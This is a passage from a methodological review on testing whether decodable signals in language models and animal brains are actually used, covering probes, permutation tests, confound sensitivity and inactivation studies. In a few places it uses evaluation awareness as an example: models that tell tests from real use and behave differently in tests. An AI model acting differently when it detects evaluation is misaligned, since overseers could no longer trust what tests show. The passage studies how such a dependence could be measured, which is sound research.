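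The same problem affects multiplication, where most answers have two or three digits. In the smallest model, the probe predicted 76% of the tokens. If its errors were independent, it would get 0.76³ = 44% of three-digit answers entirely right, which matches the model's own accuracy. In copying, where answers have five digits, the same calculation gives the probe 0.81⁵ = 35%, still well above the model's accuracy of zero. But some of that success may come from the probe's own training rather than the model. Billa notes that probes can score highly even on a model with random weights by learning the mapping from the input.

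The results support the modest claim that correct answers can be partly decodable before a model produces them. Because the tasks share a model and come in related difficulty levels, Billa counts about 48 independent observations rather than the nominal 144. The probe also targeted the answer itself, so it doesn't identify an intermediate concept the model might use to work out the answer.

Billa also tracked the effective number of dimensions in the activations for each task. A singular value measures how much the activations spread along one axis. If σ̄ᵢ is each singular value divided by their sum, the measure, called RankMe, is

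RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ)

RankMe equals 2 if the activations spread equally along two axes and not at all along the others. In every task and model, it fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. In Billa's main analysis, it reached its lowest point before the model acquired the task, for every hard task at every model size.

That regularity is weak evidence, because the fall came at nearly the same time for all the tasks, while the models acquired some of the hard ones tens of thousands of steps later. Any change that always happens early in training will precede later ones, whether or not they are related. Among tasks of similar difficulty, RankMe did not predict which one the model would acquire first. A direction that becomes decodable early would be weak evidence in the same way.

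### Probes that start near their ceiling

A refitted probe can also reach its maximum score so early in training that it leaves no later change to compare with the capability. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, through two trillion tokens of training. It used linear probes to distinguish each of 164 elements of Python in its proper role from the same token elsewhere, such as "for" at the start of a loop from "for" inside a comment.

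The probes' median accuracy was 65.3% on the untrained model, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, and 99.9% at the end of training. Wilam also tried harder contrasts, such as "for" in a loop versus "for" in a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list), but the probes still reached the ceiling.

Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each element, set them to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted tokens that the grammar made certain. This raised the loss more than removing random neurons did, and the difference kept growing during training, from a median of 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint to 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, so an extra 0.40 multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^(−0.40) = 0.67, compared with 0.94 for an extra 0.06.

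The effect of removing these neurons grew more than sixfold while probe accuracy barely changed, so an investigator who had only the accuracy would have missed most of the development. The evidence is limited because only 16 elements had suitable test positions, the 95% interval for the final figure runs from 0.10 to 0.70, and Wilam removed neurons selected by their responses instead of the probes' directions.

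A continuous score avoids the ceiling but isn't necessarily a better guide. The probes' margin, which measures how widely they separate the two groups, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8, while the effect of removing the neurons kept growing. The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. Wilam measured the size of the neurons' response both in raw units and relative to each neuron's normal variation. Over training, the response shrank in raw units for 148 of 169 elements but grew in relative units for 144, because the neurons' normal variation had shrunk too. An investigator comparing projections across checkpoints should report both measures, since later layers may respond to either.

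Wilam's method also measures noise by drawing two sets of prompts from the same distribution and comparing their results. The difference between them is the unit for judging changes over training. Between neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the pattern of responses moved by 8.56 units early in training and 3.56 later. Both changes were well above the noise, so changes in this measure could be compared.

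### Whether a rising probe score shows learning

Many studies assume that a model acquires a concept while a probe's accuracy is rising. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, object that nobody has independently validated this assumption. They compared probes with behaviour in two cases, using 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

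The first was agreement between subject and verb, as in "the keys are". In the smaller model, the probe's accuracy at predicting whether the next verb would be singular or plural rose fastest around step 297. The model's preference for grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,414, about two checkpoints later. Wang and colleagues used different sentences for the two measurements, which could explain some of the delay. The probe may also have had a shortcut, since a classifier given only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues subtracted accuracy on a control task to reduce the effect of such shortcuts.

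In the second case, the concept was how common each token is. The models' predictions came closest to plain token frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, then moved away from them as the models learned to use context. Token frequency remained highly decodable throughout, so a high probe score did not mean that the output still followed token frequency. The result doesn't show that the models had stopped using frequency, because they may still have combined it with context to make better predictions.

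Wang and colleagues propose a different measure that uses gradients. For each checkpoint, they take the directions that a probe uses and calculate π, the share of the loss gradient's squared length that lies along them. If there are k such directions in a space of d dimensions, a random choice would capture k/d on average, so they calculate

log₂ [π / (k/d)]

and subtract the same quantity for a control task. If one direction among 1,024 captures 0.4% of the squared gradient, for example, the first term is log₂(0.004 × 1,024), or about 2, meaning four times the random share.

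This measure, Concept Energy, first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. But the order depends on how the timing is defined. When it was defined as the point at which half of the total had accumulated, Concept Energy came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. The paper warns against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. The measure shows that the loss is sensitive to small movements along the probe's directions, but those directions may contain correlates of the concept.

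### A game-playing agent that learned to plan

In one case, a comparison across checkpoints agreed with an intervention. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. Nobody had given the network a planning algorithm. For each square of the board, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

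Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. At each checkpoint, they refitted the probes and measured a sign of planning. This was the number of extra puzzles, out of 1,000, that the agent solved when they made it wait five steps before moving. They report a strong correlation between this number and the probes' scores. The agent benefited reliably from the extra time only once the probes could decode its future moves well.

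This comparison is between two levels that both rise with training, so it has the same weakness as the five-checkpoint example. The labels add another problem because they come from the agent's later actions. Early in training, the agent's moves may be hard to predict simply because it wanders, so a probe could improve as the agent becomes more purposeful, whether or not the agent uses the decoded signal. Probes trained on the raw board at each checkpoint would help measure this effect. Bush and colleagues used such a baseline for the fully trained agent, and the probes on its activations did far better.

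The intervention gives stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the agent normally takes a short path. They then added the probes' directions to its activations to make it plan a longer one. At the last layer this worked in 98.8% of attempts, against 27.8% for directions from random probes. In 200 other puzzles, they made the agent push a box along a longer route 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% for random probes. Comparing checkpoints would have led to the right verdict here, but they intervened only on the trained agent, so the results don't show that the directions already guided its moves at the earlier checkpoints.

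### Learning in animals

Neuroscientists can make a similar comparison while animals learn a task, and a signal the animals use can fail to track their improvement. In *Neural correlates of perceptual learning*, Law and Gold (2008) recorded from two brain areas while training two monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. Trained monkeys solve this task using motion information represented in the middle temporal area (MT). Yet Law and Gold found neural correlates of the monkeys' improvement in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which links sensation to eye movements, and not in MT.

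In the formula, this would happen if s stayed constant in MT while β rose. The improvement could have come from a better interpretation of the same signal. An investigator who required the signal to strengthen with performance would have dismissed MT, even though it carries the information the task depends on.

*Decoding spiking activity in V4, but not V1, correlates with behavioural performance* (Lowe, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar difference. A macaque learned over about 20 days to judge whether a pattern had more or less contrast than a standard. The animal's performance over training correlated with the accuracy of decoding from V4, a later visual area, but not from V1. The V4 and V1 recordings used different patterns, which makes the areas harder to compare. The lack of correlation in V1 also doesn't show that the animal could do the task without V1, for the same reason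 as in MT.

In mice, both the signal and its relationship with behaviour changed. In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024) trained eight mice to feel a pole with their whiskers and lick only if it was in one of two positions. They imaged the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, from the first day of training. While the mice still performed near chance, 25% to 35% of neurons, depending on depth, carried significant information about the pole's position, but only 10% to 20% carried information about whether the mouse would lick. Once the mice were right more than 75% of the time, over half of the neurons carried each kind of information.

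The researchers also calculated intersection information. Among neurons where it was significant, it rose to more than 75% of the stimulus information by the end of training. They take this to mean that the mice were using the signal more efficiently.

Some of that rise would occur even if use did not change. As an animal becomes more accurate, its choices match the stimulus more often, so every signal that carries information about the stimulus also predicts the choice better. By the earlier calculation for a weakly informative bystander, the expected ratio is (2 × 0.55 − 1)² = 1% when the animal is right 55% of the time. At 82.7%, the mice's average on their best day, it is 43%. Panniello and colleagues controlled for this by selecting trials so that performance was 75% at every stage. Intersection information still increased. Choice information also increased, but only in the last stage,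 with no significant difference between the first two.

Other studies of learning, including those of language models, could use this control. An evaluator can select test items so that the model's accuracy is the same at every checkpoint, then check whether the projection predicts its answers better at later checkpoints. This selection does not rule out every alternative explanation. For example, the mice actively moved their whiskers, and a change in those movements during training could have affected both the neurons and the mice's choices.

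Information about the pole also persisted outside the task. Two days after training, the researchers presented the pole without the water reward or the lick spout. The neurons carried more than twice as much information about its position as before training, though less than at the end of training. The information had increased for pairs of positions that the mice had never had to distinguish. Learning can therefore leave a signal that is easy to decode when the animal has no decision to use it for.

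### Comparing different models

Evaluators who can't get checkpoints may still have access to several finished models. They can check whether models with a stronger signal also show more of the capability. For example, they can test whether models that separate tests from real use more sharply also behave more differently in tests. The main problem is that scale confounds the comparison, because larger models tend to have clearer internal representations and to be better at most tasks, whether or not the two are connected.

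Suppose an evaluator compares a small and a large model from each of three families and scores both the signal and the capability out of 10:

| Family | Signal, small model | Capability, small model | Signal, large model | Capability, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Across all six models, the correlation is 0.93, but it is zero among the three small models and among the three large ones, so size accounts for the entire relationship. Comparing models with the same parameter count rules out this explanation. Those models may still differ greatly in how much training they received, so it helps to match them on general ability too.

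Scale can also affect the measurement. Larger models usually have more units in each layer, so a probe has more weights and can more easily memorise its training examples. The probe might then score differently on two models that represent the concept equally well. Running control tasks with random labels on each model reveals some of this difference.

The number of models is usually small. With six independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and with three, 0.997. Models from one family are not independent, because they share a design and much of their training data. In the example, the effective number of independent models is between three and six. Even models from different companies train on overlapping web text, so they may all have learned the same association between a concept and its correlate. Finding the same direction in every family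 would then show that the association is common in the data.

In Billa's results for Pythia, a signal appeared in two models but only one acquired the capability. The models had 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The task was to work out the order of several objects from a set of clues. The larger model scored 0% for the first 10,000 steps, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The smaller one reached 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%.

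Billa presents the fall and recovery of RankMe as a precursor of the larger model's success, which came about 49,000 steps later. But RankMe also fell to a similar low at step 32 in the smaller model (6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger one) and had recovered by step 1,000, so this early reorganisation was not enough on its own to produce the capability. RankMe then declined gradually in both models, with no reversal to distinguish the smaller model's later failure. This evidence covers only one task and two models, and RankMe measures the overall shape of the activations rather than a single direction.

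Existing results on evaluation awareness provide more evidence about decodability than about this kind of dependence. Heidari's group found the separation in all six of their models, but to test dependence, an evaluator would also need to rank the models by unprompted behaviour and check whether the ranking holds when models of equal scale are compared.

Directions from different models cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate. Unit 50 in one model has no particular relationship to unit 50 in another, even if the models differ only in random seed, so the cosine similarity between the directions is meaningless. If the layers have different numbers of units, it is undefined. Raw projections aren't comparable either, because the variance of activations can differ greatly between models, as it did between Sadeghi and Becker's Llama and Gemma models. Layers also need matching, and because models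 can have different numbers of layers, relative depth is a more sensible starting point than layer number.

Investigators can compare how each model responds to the same prompts. They fit a direction separately in each model, divide its projections by their standard deviation on a common set of ordinary prompts, and compare the differences between prompts. Suppose that moving from prompt 1 to prompt 2 raises the projection by 0.5 in model A and by 2 in model B. If behaviour depends on the direction similarly in both models, the log-odds of refusal should also rise more in B than in A.

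Neither a model that refuses more in general, perhaps because it is larger, nor a prompt that raises refusal equally in every model can explain this difference of differences, because both effects cancel out. With hundreds of prompts and several models, the investigator can subtract each model's average and each prompt's average from the projections and the log-odds, and then correlate what is left. Model B may still have responded to something else in prompt 2 that A did not, and this may have moved both its projection and its refusal rate.

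## Ruling out chance and hidden common causes

A projection can predict behaviour by chance, especially if the investigator has tried many directions and kept the best, or because a hidden common cause affects both. Either could explain any of the results described so far, from matched prompts to comparisons between models, so all of these results need the same checks.

### Control directions

A control direction is one that investigators don't expect to play a role in the behaviour. They run the same tests on it as on the direction of interest. The simplest control is a random vector, but this is often too weak a comparison. The largest patterns of variation in a layer's activations may reflect broad properties of a prompt, such as its topic or format, that also affect behaviour. A fitted direction that lies partly along one of these patterns may predict behaviour better than a random vector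 does, even if the model doesn't use the concept.

Random directions used for comparison need to match the fitted direction in activation variance. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along the fitted direction and 1 along a typical random unit vector. Tripling the random vector's length would make the variances equal, but it wouldn't change the correlation with behaviour. The investigator has to draw other unit vectors, giving more weight to the high-variance principal components, and keep those along which the variance is close to 9.

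*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* applies a similar control to ablation. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction that separates visual from textual representations lowered accuracy on spatial reasoning by 15.2 percentage points more than on symbolic reasoning. When the ablation used other directions but removed the same amount of activity, the average difference was −1.9 points.

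Controls can also be as decodable as the real concept. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* created fake variables by combining recorded neural activity with random weights, then added noise until a decoder predicted them as accurately as a real variable, such as a mouse's position. An evaluator could make fake concepts from a model's activations in the same way, fit a direction to each, and check how well each direction predicts refusal. If the fake concepts predict refusal as well as evaluation awareness does, the result is not specific to evaluation awareness.

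Directions for real but irrelevant concepts, such as whether a prompt mentions food, are another useful control. The investigator should fit them with the same method and number of examples as the direction under test.

For suspected correlates, such as length, topic or difficulty, the investigator can include both signals in one regression. Suppose the projection has a correlation of 0.30 with refusal, a length direction has a correlation of 0.40 with refusal, and the two projections have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With all variables standardised (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the coefficient for the projection under test is

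(0.30 − 0.6 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.09

Most of the original relationship has disappeared. It's best to also include the measured length, because a direction fitted to length may capture length imperfectly.

This adjustment can't separate signals that always vary together, as Joshi and colleagues illustrate with sentiment and topic. It can also hide real use of the concept direction. If the model uses the direction to work out how difficult a prompt is, and difficulty then affects refusal, holding difficulty fixed removes the effect the investigator is looking for.

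### Permutation tests for grouped data

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. The investigator shuffles the data B times, recalculates the score after each shuffle, and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) points out that the test is valid for any number of shuffles, but that this number limits how small p can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

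The shuffling has to account for any groups in the data. Suppose a log contains 600 prompts, 100 versions of each of six templates. Versions of the same template tend to have similar projections and similar refusal rates. Shuffling all 600 refusals separately would break up these groups, and a chance match between the six templates' average projections and their refusal rates could look like overwhelming evidence.

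The investigator can instead shuffle refusals within each template, which tests whether the projection predicts refusal among different wordings of the same request. To compare templates, they can keep each template's 100 refusals together and shuffle these blocks. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.001 with six templates, which have 720 possible arrangements, and about 0.17 with three, which have only six. Writing more wordings for each template doesn't lower this limit.

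*Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, a neuroscience paper, also uses block shuffles. It shuffles whole blocks of trials 1,000 times and describes this as stricter than shuffling single trials because it preserves slow changes in activity.

### Nonsense correlations between drifting signals

Two unrelated signals that both change slowly will often appear correlated. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study from 2021 in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. It also gives a more realistic example, in which an electrode moves after the first 100 trials and loses the neuron it was recording. If the stimulus appeared mostly on the left in those trials, the neuron's activity will appear correlated with left-side stimuli under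 standard statistics.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how often common methods make this mistake. He simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, along with behavioural variables that had no connection to them. One variable switched between two values in blocks, and the other drifted continuously. He then predicted each variable from the neurons in 1,000 simulated sessions. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which each method found a relationship:

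| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Cross-validation, which tests predictions on trials left out of the fitting, fails because those trials share the same slow trends. Harris also tried predicting each value from the previous one and analysing only the prediction errors, a method related to the differencing used for checkpoints, but this still gave too many false positives.

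Harris got the best results from two other methods. The pseudosession method works when the experimenter generated one of the variables at random. The experimenter generates many alternative sequences by the same rules and checks whether neural activity predicts the real sequence better than the alternatives. The session permutation method works for variables the experimenter doesn't control, such as running speed. It checks whether neural activity predicts behaviour from the same session better than behaviour from other sessions. Harris recommends at least five sessions, and warns that differences between sessions could still act as a common cause. For example, if recording quality and performance both decline from one session to the next, they will appear related.

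The linear shift test needs only one session. It checks whether neural activity predicts behaviour better when the two are aligned in time than when one is shifted. The test assumes that one of the signals is stationary, meaning that it has no consistent trend from the start to the end of a session. Behaviour often has such a trend. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), the 139 recorded mice became slower and less accurate towards the end of each session.

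Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) used pseudosessions in the same task in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*. The probability that a stimulus appeared on the right switched without warning between 0.2 and 0.8. They decoded an ideal observer's estimate of this probability from activity between trials, then repeated the decoding for stimulus sequences that the mice had never seen. In one recording of 160 neurons from the orbitofrontal cortex, decoding the real estimate gave an R² of 0.35. Subtracting the median R² for the unseen sequences reduced this to 0.28, so drift and overfitting accounted for about a fifth of the original R².

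If experimenters did not randomize the variable, they can build approximate pseudosessions from real data. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, researchers joined the behavioural records from all sessions end to end and drew 200 runs of consecutive trials. These runs kept the slow changes in behaviour but were no longer aligned in time with the neural activity.

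Successive tokens in a long conversation share this kind of drift, though separate prompts to a language model don't. An evaluator who treats 2,000 tokens as 2,000 independent observations will find nonsense correlations. The evaluator can adapt session permutation by comparing each conversation's projections with behaviour in that conversation and in others of the same length. If the projection and the behaviour both rise during every conversation, mismatched pairs will show the same trend, so the trend alone can't produce a significant result.

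### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, as Méloux and colleagues recount, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They gave it 300 film reviews and tested whether the principal components of each layer's activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would leave none of these correlations significant.

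Hewitt and Liang's probes did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't help with this problem. Méloux and colleagues tested for it by training probes on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model identified sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

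In Pythia-160M, the initial word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the geographical coordinates of named places. Passing them through random layers reduced that figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training added something to what was already in the embeddings.

These comparisons test whether the concept can be decoded, not whether the model uses it. An evaluator who can run random copies of the model could extend them to behaviour by checking how well projections from the copies predict the trained model's refusals. If those projections predict refusals as well as the trained model's own do, surface properties of the prompts may be enough to explain why the trained model's projections predict refusals.

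Rotating the activations at random, another control that Méloux and colleagues suggest, is cheaper but less useful for this purpose. If Q is the rotation, then

v · (Qh) = (Qᵀv) · h

so testing a fixed direction on rotated activations is the same as testing a random direction on the original ones. Refitting a linear probe to the rotated activations doesn't help either, because the probe rotates with them and usually scores the same.

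### Correcting for the search

Investigators often test every layer and report the strongest result. If none of 80 layers is related to the behaviour and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. Trying different penalties, token positions or definitions of the behaviour adds to the number of tests.

To reduce the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real one, an investigator can choose the layer and direction on one set of prompts and test only that choice on another. All versions of a template must go into the same set, or the second set will partly repeat the first. If the investigator changes the direction after seeing results on the second set, that set has become part of the search and can't independently test the new direction.

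If there are too few prompts to split, the investigator can correct the p-values instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 80 layers would need a p-value of 0.05/80 = 0.000625 or less. A permutation test needs at least 1,599 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The correction is too strict when neighbouring layers carry nearly the same signal, as they do in a transformer. To allow for this similarity, the investigator can record the highest score in any layer after each shuffle, then compare the real highest score with these values. Nguyen's group could have used this test when they picked the best of 80 layers. If the search also refits the directions, the investigator has to refit them after every shuffle.

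The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits investigators who expect several real results and can tolerate a small proportion of false ones. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with kq/m, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Here q is the acceptable false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. Suppose the three smallest p-values from 80 layers are 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.0015, and the rest are above 0.05. With q = 0.05, the first three thresholds are 0.000625, 0.00125 and 0.001875, so all three layers pass, whereas only the one with the smallest p-value would pass a Bonferroni correction.

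Findling and colleagues found a significant signal in 73 of 242 brain regions in their electrode recordings, without correcting for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about 12. When they combined these recordings with brain imaging and limited the false-discovery rate to 1%, 58 regions were significant. Because the second analysis added imaging data, the drop from 73 to 58 doesn't measure the effect of the correction alone.

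### How strong a hidden common cause would have to be

None of these corrections rules out a hidden common cause, because a relationship that it produces is real and will recur in new data. But an investigator can calculate how strong the hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. Let s be the projection, b the behaviour (such as the log-odds of refusal) and u the hidden cause, all standardised. Suppose that

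b = βs + γu + e

u = δs + w

where β is the true effect of the projection, γ is the hidden cause's effect on behaviour, and e and w are unrelated to s. The second equation describes an association, so it holds even though u influences s and not the reverse. The coefficient δ is the average difference in u between prompts whose projections differ by one standard deviation. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

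b = (β + γδ)s + γw + e

A regression of behaviour on the projection alone therefore estimates β + γδ. If the observed coefficient is 0.30 and a hidden cause has γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.5, then γδ = 0.30 and the true effect β is zero.

Other values of γ and δ whose product is 0.30, such as γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.75, could also explain the whole result. When the true effect is zero, γ is the hidden cause's correlation with behaviour and δ is its correlation with the projection, so neither can exceed 1. A hidden cause whose correlation with either is below 0.30 therefore could not explain the whole result. One equally correlated with both would need correlations of about 0.55.

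Measured correlates help the investigator judge whether such values are plausible. Suppose a regression of refusal on the projection, length, topic and difficulty gives the values of γ below, and separate regressions of each correlate on the projection give the values of δ:

| Correlate | γ | δ | γδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Topic | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Difficulty | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

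Together, these correlates account for 0.16 of the observed coefficient of 0.30. To explain the remaining 0.14, a hidden cause would need γδ = 0.14, with δ measured while the three known correlates are held fixed. If it were as closely related to the projection as topic is (δ = 0.40), it would need γ = 0.35, which is nearly twice topic's effect on refusal but not much larger than difficulty's. The result looks less secure than it would if the original 0.30 were compared with each correlate separately.

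The comparison assumes that hidden causes are roughly as strong as measured ones, but investigators tend to measure what is easy to measure. Prompt length takes one line of code to record, while the model's subtle judgement about the user's intentions may go unrecorded and have a much larger effect.

Because of sampling error, an even weaker hidden cause could make the result statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the remaining coefficient of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.04, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.22, so a hidden cause with a product of 0.06 would be enough to make the interval include zero.

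The formula assumes that the effects are linear and that the projection's effect doesn't depend on the value of the hidden cause. It also assumes that behaviour doesn't influence the projection, so the investigator should measure the projection before the model starts to reply. The products for several hidden causes add up, so many weak causes could have the same effect as one strong one. Because the variables are standardised, the coefficients depend on the prompts, so a log with more varied requests could give different values for the same model.

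A hidden common cause can also make a direction that the model uses look unused. If γδ is −0.30 and the true effect is 0.30, the observed coefficient is zero. For example, the model might refuse more when it recognises a test, while the test prompts contain milder requests that it refuses less often.

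## How recordings compared with inactivation in brains

Tests based on recordings are worth using only if their results usually agree with those of interventions. Neuroscientists can check this when they have both recorded from a brain area and inactivated it during the same task. Inactivation is less precise than ablating a direction because it silences every signal in the tissue. These comparisons can therefore show whether recordings identify the right areas, but not the right direction within an area.

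### Recording and silencing the mouse cortex

*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) compared recordings with inactivation across the upper surface of the mouse cortex. Each mouse faced three screens with its head fixed and its front paws on a wheel. The left and right screens each showed a striped pattern at one of four contrasts, including zero (no pattern), which gave 16 conditions. The mouse earned water by turning the wheel to bring the higher-contrast pattern to the centre, or by keeping the wheel still for 1.5 seconds if there was no pattern on either screen. The mice were correct 86% of the time when there was a single high-contrast pattern.

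When a pattern appeared on one side, mice failed to respond on 16% of trials and turned the wheel the wrong way on 7%. Because mice made both kinds of mistake, the researchers could study whether a mouse moved and which way it turned the wheel as separate questions.

They imaged activity through a fluorescent signal that rises with the combined spiking of the neurons at each location, and also analysed electrode recordings from 5,898 cortical neurons. At each location, they decoded three variables, holding the others constant each time. To decode whether the mouse would move, they compared trials with the same pair of contrasts and pooled the results across the 16 conditions, which in effect gave a choice probability. To decode whether a pattern was on the left, they compared trials with the same response and the same contrast on the right. To decode the direction of a turn, they compared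 left and right turns made under the same contrasts.

Stimulus signals appeared in the visual cortex and the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, mainly on the side of the brain opposite the pattern. Signals that predicted movement had spread to most of the imaged cortex by 25 milliseconds before the wheel turned, and were strongest in the primary motor and somatosensory areas. No imaged area predicted which way the mouse would turn the wheel. Results from single neurons were similar. In the primary visual cortex, 25.2% of neurons encoded the stimulus, and in the primary somatosensory cortex, 20.1% predicted movement, but no more than 3% of neurons in any area predicted the direction.

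Zatka-Haas and colleagues used mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light, so a laser aimed at the skull could silence the cortex beneath it. They targeted 52 sites, each on only about 1.4% of trials to discourage the mice from adapting. When both sides showed equal contrast, silencing the visual cortex in one hemisphere shifted choices away from the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the frontal area shifted them by 22%. When the only pattern was on the opposite side, the mice more often failed to respond, as if no pattern were there. Across the cortex, the size of the shift from silencing a site closely matched how well activity at that site encoded the stimulus.

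The timing of the inactivation effects also matched the recordings. In another experiment, the researchers silenced areas with 25-millisecond pulses of light at different moments. Because each pulse suppresses activity for more than 100 milliseconds, the most informative pulse is the latest one that still impaired performance. That pulse came 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared for the visual cortex and 174 milliseconds after for the frontal area. Both times were close to when stimulus decoding peaked in the same area.

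Across the cortex, however, how well an area's activity predicted movement was unrelated to how silencing that area affected whether the mouse moved. Silencing the primary motor or somatosensory cortex did not change how often the mice moved, even with almost three times the laser power. Silencing the primary motor cortex did lower the wheel's peak speed by 21.2%, so activity there may affect how the movement is carried out. Zatka-Haas and colleagues caution that other areas might have compensated, or that the decision to move might depend on activity spread over too many areas for local silencing to disrupt.

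Oddly, the successful measure was plain stimulus decoding, which cannot show use on its own. Predicting behaviour with the stimulus held fixed is supposed to be the stricter test, but here it implicated the motor areas in the decision to move, and visual cortex activity did not predict the direction of a turn.

A signal can strongly affect a choice without predicting it well across repeated trials of the same stimulus if most of the variability enters later. Suppose the decision is the sum of a visual signal and noise added downstream. If the signal's standard deviation for a fixed stimulus is one tenth of the noise's, its correlation with the decision is only about 0.10, but removing the signal would still leave the animal guessing. Zatka-Haas and colleagues likewise suggest that a variable circuit outside the dorsal cortex selects the action.

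### Predicting the effects of inactivation

Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a model to predict choices from recorded activity. Let V_L and V_R be activity in the left and right visual cortex, and M_L and M_R activity in the left and right frontal area. The evidence for a left choice is

Z_L = α_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L

The weights v_c and m_c apply to the hemisphere opposite the choice, v_i and m_i apply to the hemisphere on the same side, and α_L is a constant. The evidence for a right choice, Z_R, has the same form with left and right exchanged. The probabilities follow from

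P(left) / P(no response) = exp(Z_L)

P(right) / P(no response) = exp(Z_R)

The researchers fitted the weights to imaging data from trials without inactivation. The visual weights had opposite signs, so in the fitted model, activity in the right visual cortex made left choices more likely and right ones less likely. Both frontal weights were positive, so activity in the right frontal area made either response more likely relative to no response, with a larger effect for left choices.

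To predict what inactivation would do, they set an area's activity to zero in the fitted model. For example, suppose a pattern on the left gives V_R = M_R = 1 and V_L = M_L = 0. With both constants at −1, v_c = 1.5, v_i = −1.5, m_c = 2 and m_i = 1, the model gives:

| | Left (correct) | Right (incorrect) | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing silenced | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Right visual cortex silenced | 58% | 21% | 21% |
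| Right frontal area silenced | 60% | 3% | 37% |

Silencing either area reduces correct choices and increases missed responses, but only silencing the visual cortex causes many turns in the wrong direction. The fitted model showed the same difference, and its predicted proportions of correct, incorrect and missed responses were similar to those in a new inactivation experiment.

This is strong evidence that weights fitted to recordings can predict an intervention, especially since the imaging and inactivation experiments used different mice. However, Zatka-Haas and colleagues used earlier inactivation results, not the recordings, to choose the visual and frontal areas for the model. A researcher with only recordings would have had good reason to include the primary motor cortex, because its activity predicted movement well. The model might then have wrongly predicted that silencing this area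 would stop the mice from responding.

### Two explanations for one result in monkeys

Recordings and inactivation disagreed more sharply when monkeys judged which way they were moving. Neurons in VIP predicted the monkeys' choices about twice as strongly as an optimal readout would allow, while those in MSTd roughly matched the optimal prediction. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues compared these recordings with inactivation experiments in which inactivating MSTd substantially impaired the monkeys' judgements, but inactivating VIP did not. The recordings and the VIP inactivations came from different monkeys, so the researchers repeated the VIP experiment in another animal. They injected the drug at sites where they had already found neurons with high choice correlations, and the result was similar.

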